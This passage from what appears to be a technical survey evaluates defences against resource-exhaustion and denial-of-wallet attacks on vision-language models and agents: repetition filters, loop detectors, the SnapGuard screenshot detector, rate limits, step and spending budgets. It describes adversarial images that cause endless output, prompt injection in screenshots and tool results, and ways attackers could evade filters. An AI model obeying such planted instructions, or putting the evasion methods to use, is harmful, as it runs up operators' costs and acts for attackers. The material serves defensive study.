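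The rule uses thresholds of 0.20 for novelty and 0.55 for the share of repeated words, which is one minus the novelty. It also looks for a phrase of up to four words that occurs three times in a row. The paper does not specify how the rule combines these conditions. If a repeated share of 0.55 were enough by itself, the rule would probably stop many ordinary long answers, so the small savings suggest that it is stricter.

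A loop can escape both kinds of check. If the model repeats a ten-word sentence, no phrase of four words or fewer occurs three times in a row. Novelty falls slowly because the calculation includes everything the model wrote before the loop began. If an answer contains 100 different words and then starts to repeat them, novelty reaches 0.20 only at the 500th word. In a separate test with the 512-token cap, LingoLoop's answers on Qwen2.5-VL averaged about 435 words, so the cap would end such an answer before the rule did.

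The cap therefore probably explains part of the poor result. With a cap of 2,048 tokens, the same answer could run to about 1,775 words, and stopping it at the 500th word would save 72% of it. In LingoLoop's longest test, where answers averaged 23,055 tokens, even a rule that stopped the answer after 1,000 tokens would save about 96%. The 5.7% figure shouldn't discourage an operator who has to allow very long answers.

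Sampling, which Ni and colleagues used in this comparison, may also matter because it can break some loops that greedy decoding would continue. JPPO's answers seldom loop, so the rule can catch few of them.

A rule that checks only recent text avoids the problem of the long beginning. Xing and colleagues stopped an answer when at least 30% of the four-token sequences in its latest 128 tokens were repeats. On 100 attacked pictures per model, the rule cut off only 29 answers on Qwen3-VL and 26 on InternVL3, but this shortened the average answer by 27% and 36%. The rule can still miss a loop if the repeating passage is longer than about 87 tokens, because too little of it recurs within the 128-token window.

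The InternVL3 figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the study. If all 100 answers were about equally long, as they were in the main test, cutting off 26 of them could save at most 26%. The paper also does not report how many normal answers the rule interrupted. An operator would need that number before using the rule, because normal answers such as price lists and transcribed tables can also repeat phrases.

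### Making repetition less likely

A service can also discourage repetition from the start with a repetition penalty, which lowers the score of tokens that have already appeared and so makes new ones more likely. Xing and colleagues found that a penalty of 1.2, where 1 means no penalty, shortened attacked answers by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. If those answers were as long as in the main test, InternVL3's would fall from about 1,022 tokens to 345, not far above the normal 240 or so.

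This was the strongest result among the filters tested with images, but the penalty changed 94 of 100 normal answers on Qwen3-VL and 51 on InternVL3. Their average length changed by only −4% and +7%, respectively, and a reworded caption may be just as good. The risk is greater when the correct answer must contain repetition, as when a model copies a form with the same entry on every line.

Other methods come from work on text models. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes RAP, a procedure for choosing how strong the penalty should be. It tries several settings and picks the one with the highest value of

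P × (1 − R)³

where P is performance on the task and R is the share of repetitive output. A setting with 90% performance and 20% repetition scores 0.46, while one with 85% performance and 5% repetition scores 0.73. RAP would choose the latter, and so give up a little accuracy for much less repetition.

Unlikelihood training changes the model itself by penalising it during training for giving high probability to tokens it has already used. In one text experiment, this reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 44.2% to 1.3%. The experiment measured repetition in ordinary use, so it doesn't show how a model trained this way would respond to an image optimised to make it start repeating again.

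For images, the nearest equivalent is a training method, described in the survey, that teaches object detectors to ignore phantom objects in the background, which otherwise slow them down. On a small graphics processor, it raised a detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 frames per second but lowered its accuracy on normal images by 4.4%. The method would not help a model that writes text, and Zhang and colleagues found almost no defences built to stop runaway answers from vision-language models.

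### Detectors built for runaway text

*Breaking the Loop* (2025) presents RecurrentDetector, which checks for loops in the model's internal activity rather than in its words. At each step, a small classifier compares the current state with earlier ones, and the system ends the answer when their similarity exceeds 0.95. According to the survey, it classified 95.2% of cases correctly, wrongly flagged 2.6% of normal ones and added 0.36 milliseconds.

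Attacks are likely to be rare, so even with a false-alarm rate of 2.6%, the detector could interrupt more normal answers than attacked ones. Suppose a service receives 100,000 requests a day and 1% are attacks. If the rate holds for whole answers, the detector would interrupt about 2,600 normal answers to stop at most 1,000 attacked ones. Slowing suspicious requests, or asking the user whether to continue, would do less harm than ending them.

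RecurrentDetector needs access to the model's internal states, so customers of a closed service can't use it, but a company that runs an open model can. The tests covered six open models and 4,000 text prompts, so its error rates on attacked images are unknown.

PD³F, another defence for text models, monitors resource use instead of repetition. It scores requests by running time, memory, processor use, and input and output length, and uses the scores to decide which requests to serve when the system is busy. It also raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token when an answer seems maliciously long. It detected more than 99% of attacks in three text tests and increased the throughput of legitimate users by up to 500%.

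PD³F flags requests far outside the usual range, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this can produce many false alarms on demanding work such as writing long programs, though they give no rate. The same problem would arise with images. If most users of a service want captions of 40 to 80 tokens, a common statistical rule for outliers would flag anything above 140, including every full-page transcription. Separate thresholds for captioning and transcription would reduce the problem if the service can identify which task the user has requested.

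### Finding instructions in screenshots

None of these filters is designed to detect readable instructions in an image. *SnapGuard* (Du, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that examines each screenshot before an agent acts on it, combining a measurement of the picture with a search for suspicious text.

The measurement is

V = average of g² − (average of g)²

where g is how sharply the brightness changes at a pixel. V is high for a page with varied detail and low for one with large smooth areas. The team had noticed that malicious content tends to make a page smoother, so SnapGuard flags screenshots with V below 4,450. Two normal examples in the paper scored about 17,000, while two malicious ones scored 457 and 2,672.

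For the text search, SnapGuard reads the screenshot twice, once unchanged and once with nearly white areas inverted, which can reveal pale text on a white background. It then looks for four kinds of wording: prompts to click something, requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link, and orders to override the user's task.

Du and colleagues tested it on 2,185 malicious images from eight attacks and 948 normal ones. It detected an average of 66% of the attacks. It detected 81% to 82% of the instructions from VPI-Bench, the benchmark of pop-ups and messages described earlier, but only 13% of one set of altered product screenshots. GPT-4o, when asked to spot the attacks, detected 55% and raised no false alarms.

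SnapGuard wrongly flagged 4% of normal images with embedded text and 14% of normal screenshots. The 14% rate is a serious problem for an agent that takes many screenshots. If errors were independent, a task with ten normal screenshots would have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. But an agent often sees the same page several times, so the errors would cluster in fewer tasks.

SnapGuard took 1.81 seconds per image, compared with 14.5 for GPT-4o, and needed no graphics processor. It spent almost all of that time reading the text. Checking ten screenshots would still add about 18 seconds to an agent's task.

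It is less certain that SnapGuard would detect a resource-exhaustion attack, because all eight test attacks aimed at other harms, such as malicious clicks and stolen credentials. Such an attack could use a notice that the research is only 60% complete, with no link, password request or order to abandon the task. An operator could add patterns for this wording, but they might also match ordinary websites that urge readers to check several sources.

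### When the attacker knows about the filter

Most of these tests used attacks that were not designed to get past the filter. Ni and colleagues reused their finished inputs, and Xing and colleagues used fixed attack images. An attacker who knows that a service compresses uploads can also compress the image during optimisation and keep only the changes that still lengthen the answer. The measured savings may therefore shrink once a filter becomes widely known.

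An attacker using ChronoPatch wouldn't need to know about the filter, because the search runs on the target itself and any filter there already affects which pictures it keeps. Random resizing might still help, because the same picture would then give different results across queries, and the attacker would need more queries to find one that works reliably.

Detectors have similar weaknesses. An attacker could add texture to a page to raise SnapGuard's measurement, or reword an instruction to avoid the patterns it looks for. Zhang and colleagues note that RecurrentDetector might miss loops that repeat the same meaning in different words.

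## Tests of rate limits, step limits and spending budgets

A limit caps what any request, task or account can use. Unlike a filter, it doesn't have to recognise or weaken an attack, but it also restricts legitimate work that needs a lot of resources. The table lists the main limits in roughly the order in which they apply to a request. "Partly" means that a limit reduces the damage on that route without setting a firm maximum.

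| Limit | Endless output | Chained calls | Costly search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image size and count | No | Partly | Partly |
| Requests per user | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Tokens or estimated cost per user | Yes | Yes | Only if it counts searches |
| Output cap | Yes | No | No |
| Timeout | Yes | Only if it covers the whole task | Only if it covers the search |
| Steps per task | No | Yes | Partly |
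| Searches and results per task | No | Partly | Yes |
| Money per task and account | Yes, with an output cap | Yes | Only if it counts searches |
| Separate queue for costly work | Protects other users | Protects other users | Protects other users |

### Image size and count

A service can enforce these limits before it runs the model. On GPT-6 Astra, five pictures at the default setting can use up to 180,000 visual tokens, which cost $1.80 at the input price of $10 per million tokens. The "high" setting allows up to 3,000 tokens per picture, so the same five cost at most $0.15. This limit still allows a picture of about 1,600 by 1,600 pixels, which is enough for most photographs but perhaps not for the small print on an engineering drawing.

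Limits on image size don't prevent endless outputs, because the altered images in the white-box experiments worked even on models that shrank them to 224 by 224 pixels.

### Why counting requests is not enough

Ni and colleagues tested a request limit on their four-processor server. Each account could send two requests at once and was allowed another every 12 seconds, or five a minute. Normal users averaged at most one request a minute. The attacker used a single account and averaged 2.2 to 2.7 requests a minute on Qwen2.5-VL and 2.6 to 3.5 on BLIP-2.

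The team replayed the same requests with no controls, with the request limit alone, with the limit plus the WildGuard filter for harmful requests, and with the limit plus the rule that stops repetitive answers. The table gives results for COCO photographs first, then ImageNet photographs. Load and delay mean the same as in the earlier server calculations.

| Model and controls | JPPO requests admitted | Load | Delay to normal users |
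|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, none | 100% / 100% | 1.04 / 1.07 | 42.9× / 47.6× |
| Qwen2.5-VL, request limit | 91% / 88% | 1.01 / 1.02 | 13.1× / 16.2× |
| Qwen2.5-VL, limit and WildGuard | 90% / 87% | 1.00 / 1.02 | 14.5× / 18.0× |
| Qwen2.5-VL, limit and repetition rule | 91% / 88% | 1.00 / 1.01 | 12.4× / 15.4× |
| BLIP-2, none | 100% / 100% | 1.10 / 1.05 | 108.6× / 94.2× |
| BLIP-2, request limit | 83% / 90% | 1.04 / 1.01 | 80.7× / 76.8× |
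| BLIP-2, limit and WildGuard | 83% / 89% | 1.03 / 1.01 | 86.4× / 80.1× |
| BLIP-2, limit and repetition rule | 83% / 90% | 1.01 / 0.99 | 72.5× / 66.3× |

On Qwen2.5-VL, rejecting about a tenth of the attack requests cut the delay by two-thirds. When a server is near full load, a small change in load has a large effect on delay, so even a weak limit can help a lot. But the server was still at or near full load under every set of controls. Each run measured only 5,000 submitted requests, and wherever the load stays above 1, a longer attack would increase the delays further.

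The attacker's average rate was below the limit, so the server rejected requests only when several happened to arrive close together. It would have accepted every request if the attacker had waited at least 12 seconds between them.

Under the limit, an attacker can also use far more of the server than a normal user can. The four processors provide 240 seconds of processing time a minute. On Qwen2.5-VL and COCO, five normal requests take 23 seconds, while five JPPO requests take 120, half the total. On BLIP-2, the normal requests take 2 seconds and the JPPO requests take 98.

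A stricter request limit would hurt normal users before it stopped the attack. When normal traffic uses 80% of capacity, the Qwen2.5-VL server has 48 seconds of processing time to spare each minute, enough for two JPPO requests. The limit would have to be below two requests a minute to protect against even one attacker, and a person who uploaded several photographs in a row would soon reach it.

### Counting tokens or processing time

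A service can instead limit each user's processing time. If the Qwen2.5-VL server allowed every account 10 seconds of processing a minute, about twice what a normal user needs, one attacker could get a JPPO answer only every 2.4 minutes and would take up 4% of the server's capacity. Overloading the server would take five such accounts, while one is enough under the request limit.

The service doesn't know in advance how many tokens an answer will use, so it has to reserve an amount and correct it later. According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, its service estimates the input tokens when a request arrives, corrects the estimate during processing, and counts output tokens as the model produces them. OpenAI instead counts each request as the larger of its output cap and an estimate based on the length of its text. A needlessly high cap therefore uses up a developer's allowance even when the answers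 are short.

#### Deciding whose request runs next

Ni and colleagues' server handled requests in order of arrival, and they didn't test other scheduling methods. A server could instead track the total tokens or processing time each user has received and serve the waiting user with the lowest total. An attacker who has just received a 24-second answer would then wait behind everybody who has used less. This method doesn't reject anybody, and a heavy user can still use the whole server when nobody else is waiting.

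Such a scheduler cannot help a user whose request arrives while long answers already occupy every processor. On BLIP-2, a request that needs 0.4 seconds could wait up to 20 seconds. A limit of one running request per account would keep a single attacker to one of the four processors. That limit isn't enough by itself, since normal traffic at 80% load needs 3.2 processors and the attacker would leave only three. Together with the scheduler, it should work against an attacker with one account, because the attacker's next request would wait whenever normal users were queuing.

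A separate queue for compute-heavy requests has a similar drawback. If the operator reserved one of the four processors for long answers, the other three could not keep up with normal traffic unless some of that traffic moved to the reserved processor too. The service also can't detect from an altered picture that its answer will be long, so it would have to start the answer normally and move it to the slower queue once it passed a certain length.

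### Caching identical requests

JPPO inputs are slow to build, so an attacker has a strong reason to reuse them. A response cache can return a stored answer for exact copies without running the model. Prompt caching doesn't help, because the model still generates a new answer each time.

Ni and colleagues estimated that, to prevent overload, the cache would have to recognise 35% to 50% of repeated requests on Qwen2.5-VL and 65% to 85% on BLIP-2, where each missed request does more damage relative to normal traffic.

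These rates are realistic only if the attacker sends exact copies. Changing one pixel slightly would make the file different and probably preserve most of the attack's effect, though the team did not test this. A cache that also matched similar pictures would catch more variants, but it might return one invoice's details in answer to a question about another. Caching is worth having because it blocks the simplest form of the attack, but an operator should not rely on it to stop other forms.

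### Output caps and timeouts

The server test did not vary the output cap or include a timeout, but the earlier overload formula gives a rough estimate of how much such limits would help. If the cap is c times the length of an average normal answer, an attacked answer can take at most about c times as long. To overload a server already at 80% load, the attacker must then send at least 1/(1 + 4c) of all requests. That share is 11% with a cap at twice the normal length and 2.4% at ten times.

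A tight cap suits a service whose answers are all about equally long. Normal Qwen2.5-VL captions averaged 80 words in Ni and colleagues' tests, with a standard deviation of only 10, so a cap at twice the average would cut off very few. A service that both captions photographs and transcribes documents needs a separate cap for each job, because a cap long enough for a full page would give captioning almost no protection.

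A timeout catches slow requests that a token limit doesn't, such as those with a long wait for a tool. Normal requests on the same model took 4.6 seconds, and a 10-second limit would raise the share of attack requests needed to cause an overload from 4.6% to about 10%. When time runs out, the service has to cancel the model's work, because if it only closes the connection, the processor keeps generating output that the user never receives.

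### Four limits on an agent's chain

In their denial-of-wallet study, Zhang, Xia and colleagues tested a set of limits for agents at three settings. The program that runs the agent checks these limits after each tool result, before it sends the longer history back to the model.

| Limit | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens per session | 20,000 | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Input tokens per call | 8,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
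| Growth in input between calls, in tokens | 5,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Growth compared with the first input | 2× | 3× | 10× |
| Tool-using turns in a row | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Tool calls per session | 10 | 15 | 30 |
| Spending per session | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

The relative growth limit applies only when the input has grown by more than 2,000 tokens, so a small increase after a very short first prompt doesn't trigger it.

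The team replayed the records of 41 attacks through these limits, and each of the three settings stopped all 41. The growth limit mattered most. Without it, five of the six types of attack ran for two to four more turns and cost 4 to 15 times as much before they were stopped. The moderate growth limit raised two false alarms in 1,050 normal sessions.

A replayed attack can't adapt to the defence, so the team also constructed seven sequences to test the individual limits. Most of them grew slowly enough to avoid the growth limit, but one of the other limits stopped them. None cost more than $0.105 under the moderate setting.

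The limits also worked with live models. In one set of 25 attack sessions, they stopped 23, and a provider's own limit on request size stopped the other two. In a separate test with a Mistral model, the limits blocked all 10 attacks and let all 20 normal four-step tasks finish.

#### Applying the limits to images

All these tests used text, and the settings would need to change for images. One image at Claude's highest resolution adds 4,784 tokens. If the agent's first prompt had 1,500 tokens, that image would increase the input by 3.2 times the prompt's size, and the moderate setting would classify this as an attack and end the session. An agent that started with 2,000 tokens and kept every full-screen screenshot would exceed the moderate limit of 20,000 tokens per call on its eighth call.

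An operator could raise the thresholds or leave expected images out of the growth calculation, since their token counts are known in advance. Leaving them out would be safe only with a separate limit on the number of images, because an attacker could otherwise make the history grow using images alone.

Shortening the history is another way to make room. In the team's earlier test, most of the history-dependent tasks still worked with summaries, which were short lists of facts that a program wrote without another model call. A program can extract facts much more easily from structured text than from a screenshot, so this method might lose more information with images.

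#### When limits cut off real work

The moderate limit on consecutive tool turns stopped all 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps at the sixth turn. The team then changed the rule to restrict long chains only when the history was also growing suspiciously. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, and the full set of limits still stopped all 41 recorded attacks. However, the $0.10 spending limit still cut off seven of the legitimate tasks.

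To deal with that, Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried a budget that grows with progress. A task starts with $0.10, and the limit rises to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the host program confirms that the agent has reached certain milestones. The model can't raise the limit by reporting its own progress, which matters because LoopTrap-style attacks mislead the model about how much remains to be done.

Agents completed 13 of 24 tasks with a fixed budget of $0.10 and 22 with the staged budget. The fixed budget interrupted nine tasks, each of which had reached nine of its ten milestones, so the operator paid for nearly all of each task and got no result.

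The comparison doesn't show that checking for progress helps, because the staged budget also allowed more money. A fixed limit of $0.16 might have done just as well. The order of the runs seems to have mattered too. Eight of the nine interruptions happened when the fixed-budget run came first. When it came second, the provider had cached 43% of the input, compared with 15% for runs that came first, and the same task cost less. An operator who sets a budget from average costs should leave room for sessions in which the cache doesn't help.

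### What a step limit cannot prevent

A step limit caps the length of a chain of calls, but it has little effect on whether an agent obeys a planted instruction. Rashidi (2026), in *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, tested GPT-4o-mini on 20 tasks with limits of three, five and seven turns. When the first tool result contained the instruction, the agent obeyed it in 60%, 60% and 65% of cases respectively.

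In one typical successful attack, the agent took only two steps, reading an email thread and then sending the attacker a message. The tasks needed at most three tools, so even the lowest limit allowed enough steps to complete them. Rashidi measured unauthorised actions in text experiments, not resource use. But a single unauthorised action can start a background script like those in the OpenClaw experiment, and a step limit doesn't stop such a script.

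In ordinary chains, a step limit cuts input by a larger proportion than it cuts steps, because the agent rereads its history at every call. The example agent from the earlier calculations reads 1.94 million tokens over 50 calls and 500,000 over 25, a reduction of almost three-quarters.

Hou and colleagues list the limits in common agent frameworks. LangChain and CrewAI cap the number of iterations, LangGraph has a recursion limit, and the OpenAI Agents SDK caps the number of turns and raises an error when an agent exceeds it. These limits are hard stops if the developer leaves them on and they cover the whole loop. AutoGen uses termination conditions that the developer chooses, so how strictly it stops an agent depends on the condition.

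Step limits aren't interchangeable between frameworks. Rashidi had to set LangGraph's recursion limit to 17 to allow five agent turns, because LangGraph counts the internal stages of a turn separately. A developer who copied that limit into a framework that counts whole turns would allow 17 turns instead of five.

### Limits on searches

The defence studies did not test limits on image searches, so the benefit of such limits has to be estimated. Suppose a system searches for each of 20 objects in a picture and reranks 256 pages per search, using late interaction with 1,024 embeddings for each query and each page. Reranking takes about 690 billion multiplications. Limiting the system to three searches and 100 pages per search cuts this to about 40 billion, a seventeenth as many.

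The operator should also limit how many images the search passes to the vision-language model and how often the system may repeat a search with wider settings. Switches to exhaustive search need a separate limit, because one such search could take as much time as hundreds of normal ones. The main drawback of these limits is lower accuracy. For example, a system that reranks only the top 100 pages will miss the right page if the first stage ranks it 101st.

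Limits on adding items to a collection slow down an attacker who wants to plant many pages, but they don't reduce the computation needed to search the planted pages. OpenAI, for example, allows 300 file-adding requests a minute for each of its vector stores.

### Hard stops and alerts at the major providers

The providers' own limits protect the providers first, and they vary in what happens when a customer reaches one.

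| Provider and limit | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, requests and tokens per minute | Hard stop until the allowance refills |
| Anthropic, monthly spending cap of $500, $1,000 or $200,000, depending on the customer's tier | Hard stop until the next month or a higher limit |
| Anthropic, lower spending limit set by the customer | Hard stop, with some exceptions |
| OpenAI, requests and tokens per minute or day | Hard stop until the allowance refills |
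| OpenAI, notice of sustained use near a rate limit | Alert only |

Customers can divide an Anthropic account into workspaces. A spending limit on the default workspace may not stop some kinds of use, including sessions of Anthropic's managed agents, but the limit for the whole organisation does cover them. Anthropic sets no monthly cap for customers with individually arranged limits.

OpenAI approves a monthly usage limit for each organisation and recommends that customers also set their own spending limits. Its guide to rate limits does not specify whether these customer-set limits stop requests or only send a warning, so an operator should test this before relying on them. Mistral AI's *Usage limits* lists a monthly spending limit for each workspace, and limits on requests per second and on tokens per minute and per month.

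A hard monthly spending cap can still take effect very late. In Anthropic's lowest standard tier, a customer can send Claude Fable 5.2 up to 500,000 uncached input tokens a minute, which cost $4. At that rate, the customer would reach the $500 monthly cap in just over two hours, or sooner if the model also wrote long answers. The application would then be unavailable until the next month unless Anthropic raised the limit.

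None of these limits distinguishes between an application's users. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns that its limits "are not individual user allowances", and Anthropic's also apply to the whole organisation. One user sending about 105 pictures a minute at the highest resolution would use up the 500,000 tokens, and every other user would get errors. OpenAI therefore advises developers to give each user a daily, weekly or monthly limit, with a hard stop or a manual review for those who exceed it.

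Retries can make such an outage worse. Failed requests count toward OpenAI's per-minute limit, so an application that keeps resending them delays its own recovery. One upload can also lead to 18 requests if the application tries each request six times and its software library makes three attempts each time. OpenAI recommends limiting both the number of attempts and the total time, and letting only one layer of software retry.

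OWASP's advice on unbounded consumption overlaps with much of this. It recommends checks on input size, request limits and user quotas, timeouts, monitoring, and limits on queued and total actions. It also advises services to hide token probabilities, which would have halved VLMInferSlow's strongest result. It does not specifically recommend a cap on tokens or spending, although those limits address denial of wallet most directly.

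OWASP suggests adding capacity automatically when demand rises. This keeps a service available during an attack, but the operator has to pay for the extra capacity the attacker uses, so it is safe only with a limit on how much can be added. Once the service reaches that limit, it can degrade gracefully, as OWASP also recommends, for example by accepting only smaller images and giving shorter answers.

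### A worked example

Suppose a company offers a free assistant that answers questions about a photograph and can search for related images. It runs on GPT-6 Astra, which costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. The figures for normal use below are assumptions, and a real operator would take them from its own records. The limits are several times what a typical task needs.

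| | Normal use | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded images per task | 1, with 1,229 tokens | 2, with 3,000 tokens each |
| Output tokens per call | 150 | 800 |
| Model calls per task | 3 | 8 |
| New tool results per call, in tokens | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Tasks per user per day | 5 | 40 |
| Cost per task | $0.17 | $1.00 |
| Cost per user per day | $0.84 | $5.00 |

The instructions take 2,000 tokens, and the agent keeps its whole history, including its own answers. In the worst case, a task starts with 2,000 + 2 × 3,000 = 8,000 tokens, and each call adds 4,000 + 800 = 4,800. Over eight calls, the input comes to

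8 × 8,000 + 28 × 4,800 = 198,400 tokens

which cost $1.98 without caching. The output adds 8 × 800 = 6,400 tokens, or $0.32, for a total of $2.30 per task.

With 40 tasks a day, a single user could run up a daily bill of $92, about 110 times the normal amount, without exceeding any of the first five limits. The bill can get this large because the effects of those limits multiply, even though each limit looks modest. The limit of $1 per task reduces the daily maximum to $40, and the limit of $5 per user reduces it to $5.

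The $5 maximum holds only if, before each call, the program checks that the remaining budget covers the known cost of the input plus the cost of the longest answer the cap allows, and reserves that amount. A program that checks only what it has already spent can go over budget by one full call. In the worst case above, a task has spent about $0.77 after four calls, so a fifth, costing about $0.31, can still start. If the user runs two such tasks at once, both can pass the check before either is charged, and the daily total could reach about $5.62.

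Without the output cap, the overshoot would be much larger, because a single answer of 128,000 tokens costs $6.40. A spending limit therefore needs an output cap to be reliable. The calculation leaves out the cost of the searches, which the operator would have to add to the budget at a fixed price per search.

The limits affect legitimate users unevenly. A task of normal size can use all eight calls within its $1 budget, but one with the largest images and tool results can use only four. People who need help with detailed scans are therefore the most likely to have a task cut off. The assistant could warn the user as the budget runs low and return what it has found so far, which would avoid the waste that Zhang, Xia and colleagues saw in tasks stopped just before the end.

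#### Many accounts and a shared budget

A per-user limit gives little protection if attackers can easily open more accounts. Ni and colleagues' attacker used only one account, so their results don't show how well the request limit would work against an attacker with several.

Suppose the assistant's 2,000 active users normally cost about $1,690 a day in total, and the company caps total spending at $3,000. An attacker with about 260 accounts could use up the remaining $1,310 by running up $5 on each. The cap would limit the company's loss, but the assistant would stop working for everybody once the cap was reached. Zhang, Xia and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a single task. A budget stops an attack from continually adding to the bill, but the attack can use up the money before the work is done.

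Dividing the total budget reduces this problem. If new accounts share a pool of $300 a day, an attacker who opens hundreds of them can exhaust only that pool, and established users keep their access. Anthropic does something similar with its customers, who may start with lower limits that rise as they build up a history. However, genuine new users may find the assistant unavailable during an attack, and an attacker can get around the division by preparing accounts well in advance.

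When an attacker without an account plants an image on a web page, account limits apply only to the users whose agents visit the page. If the image affects the agents of 1,000 users at $1 per task, the total could reach $1,000 while each user stays within their own limits and no single account looks unusual. The operator would have to notice that many expensive tasks involved the same page, and could then block that page without lowering anyone's limit.
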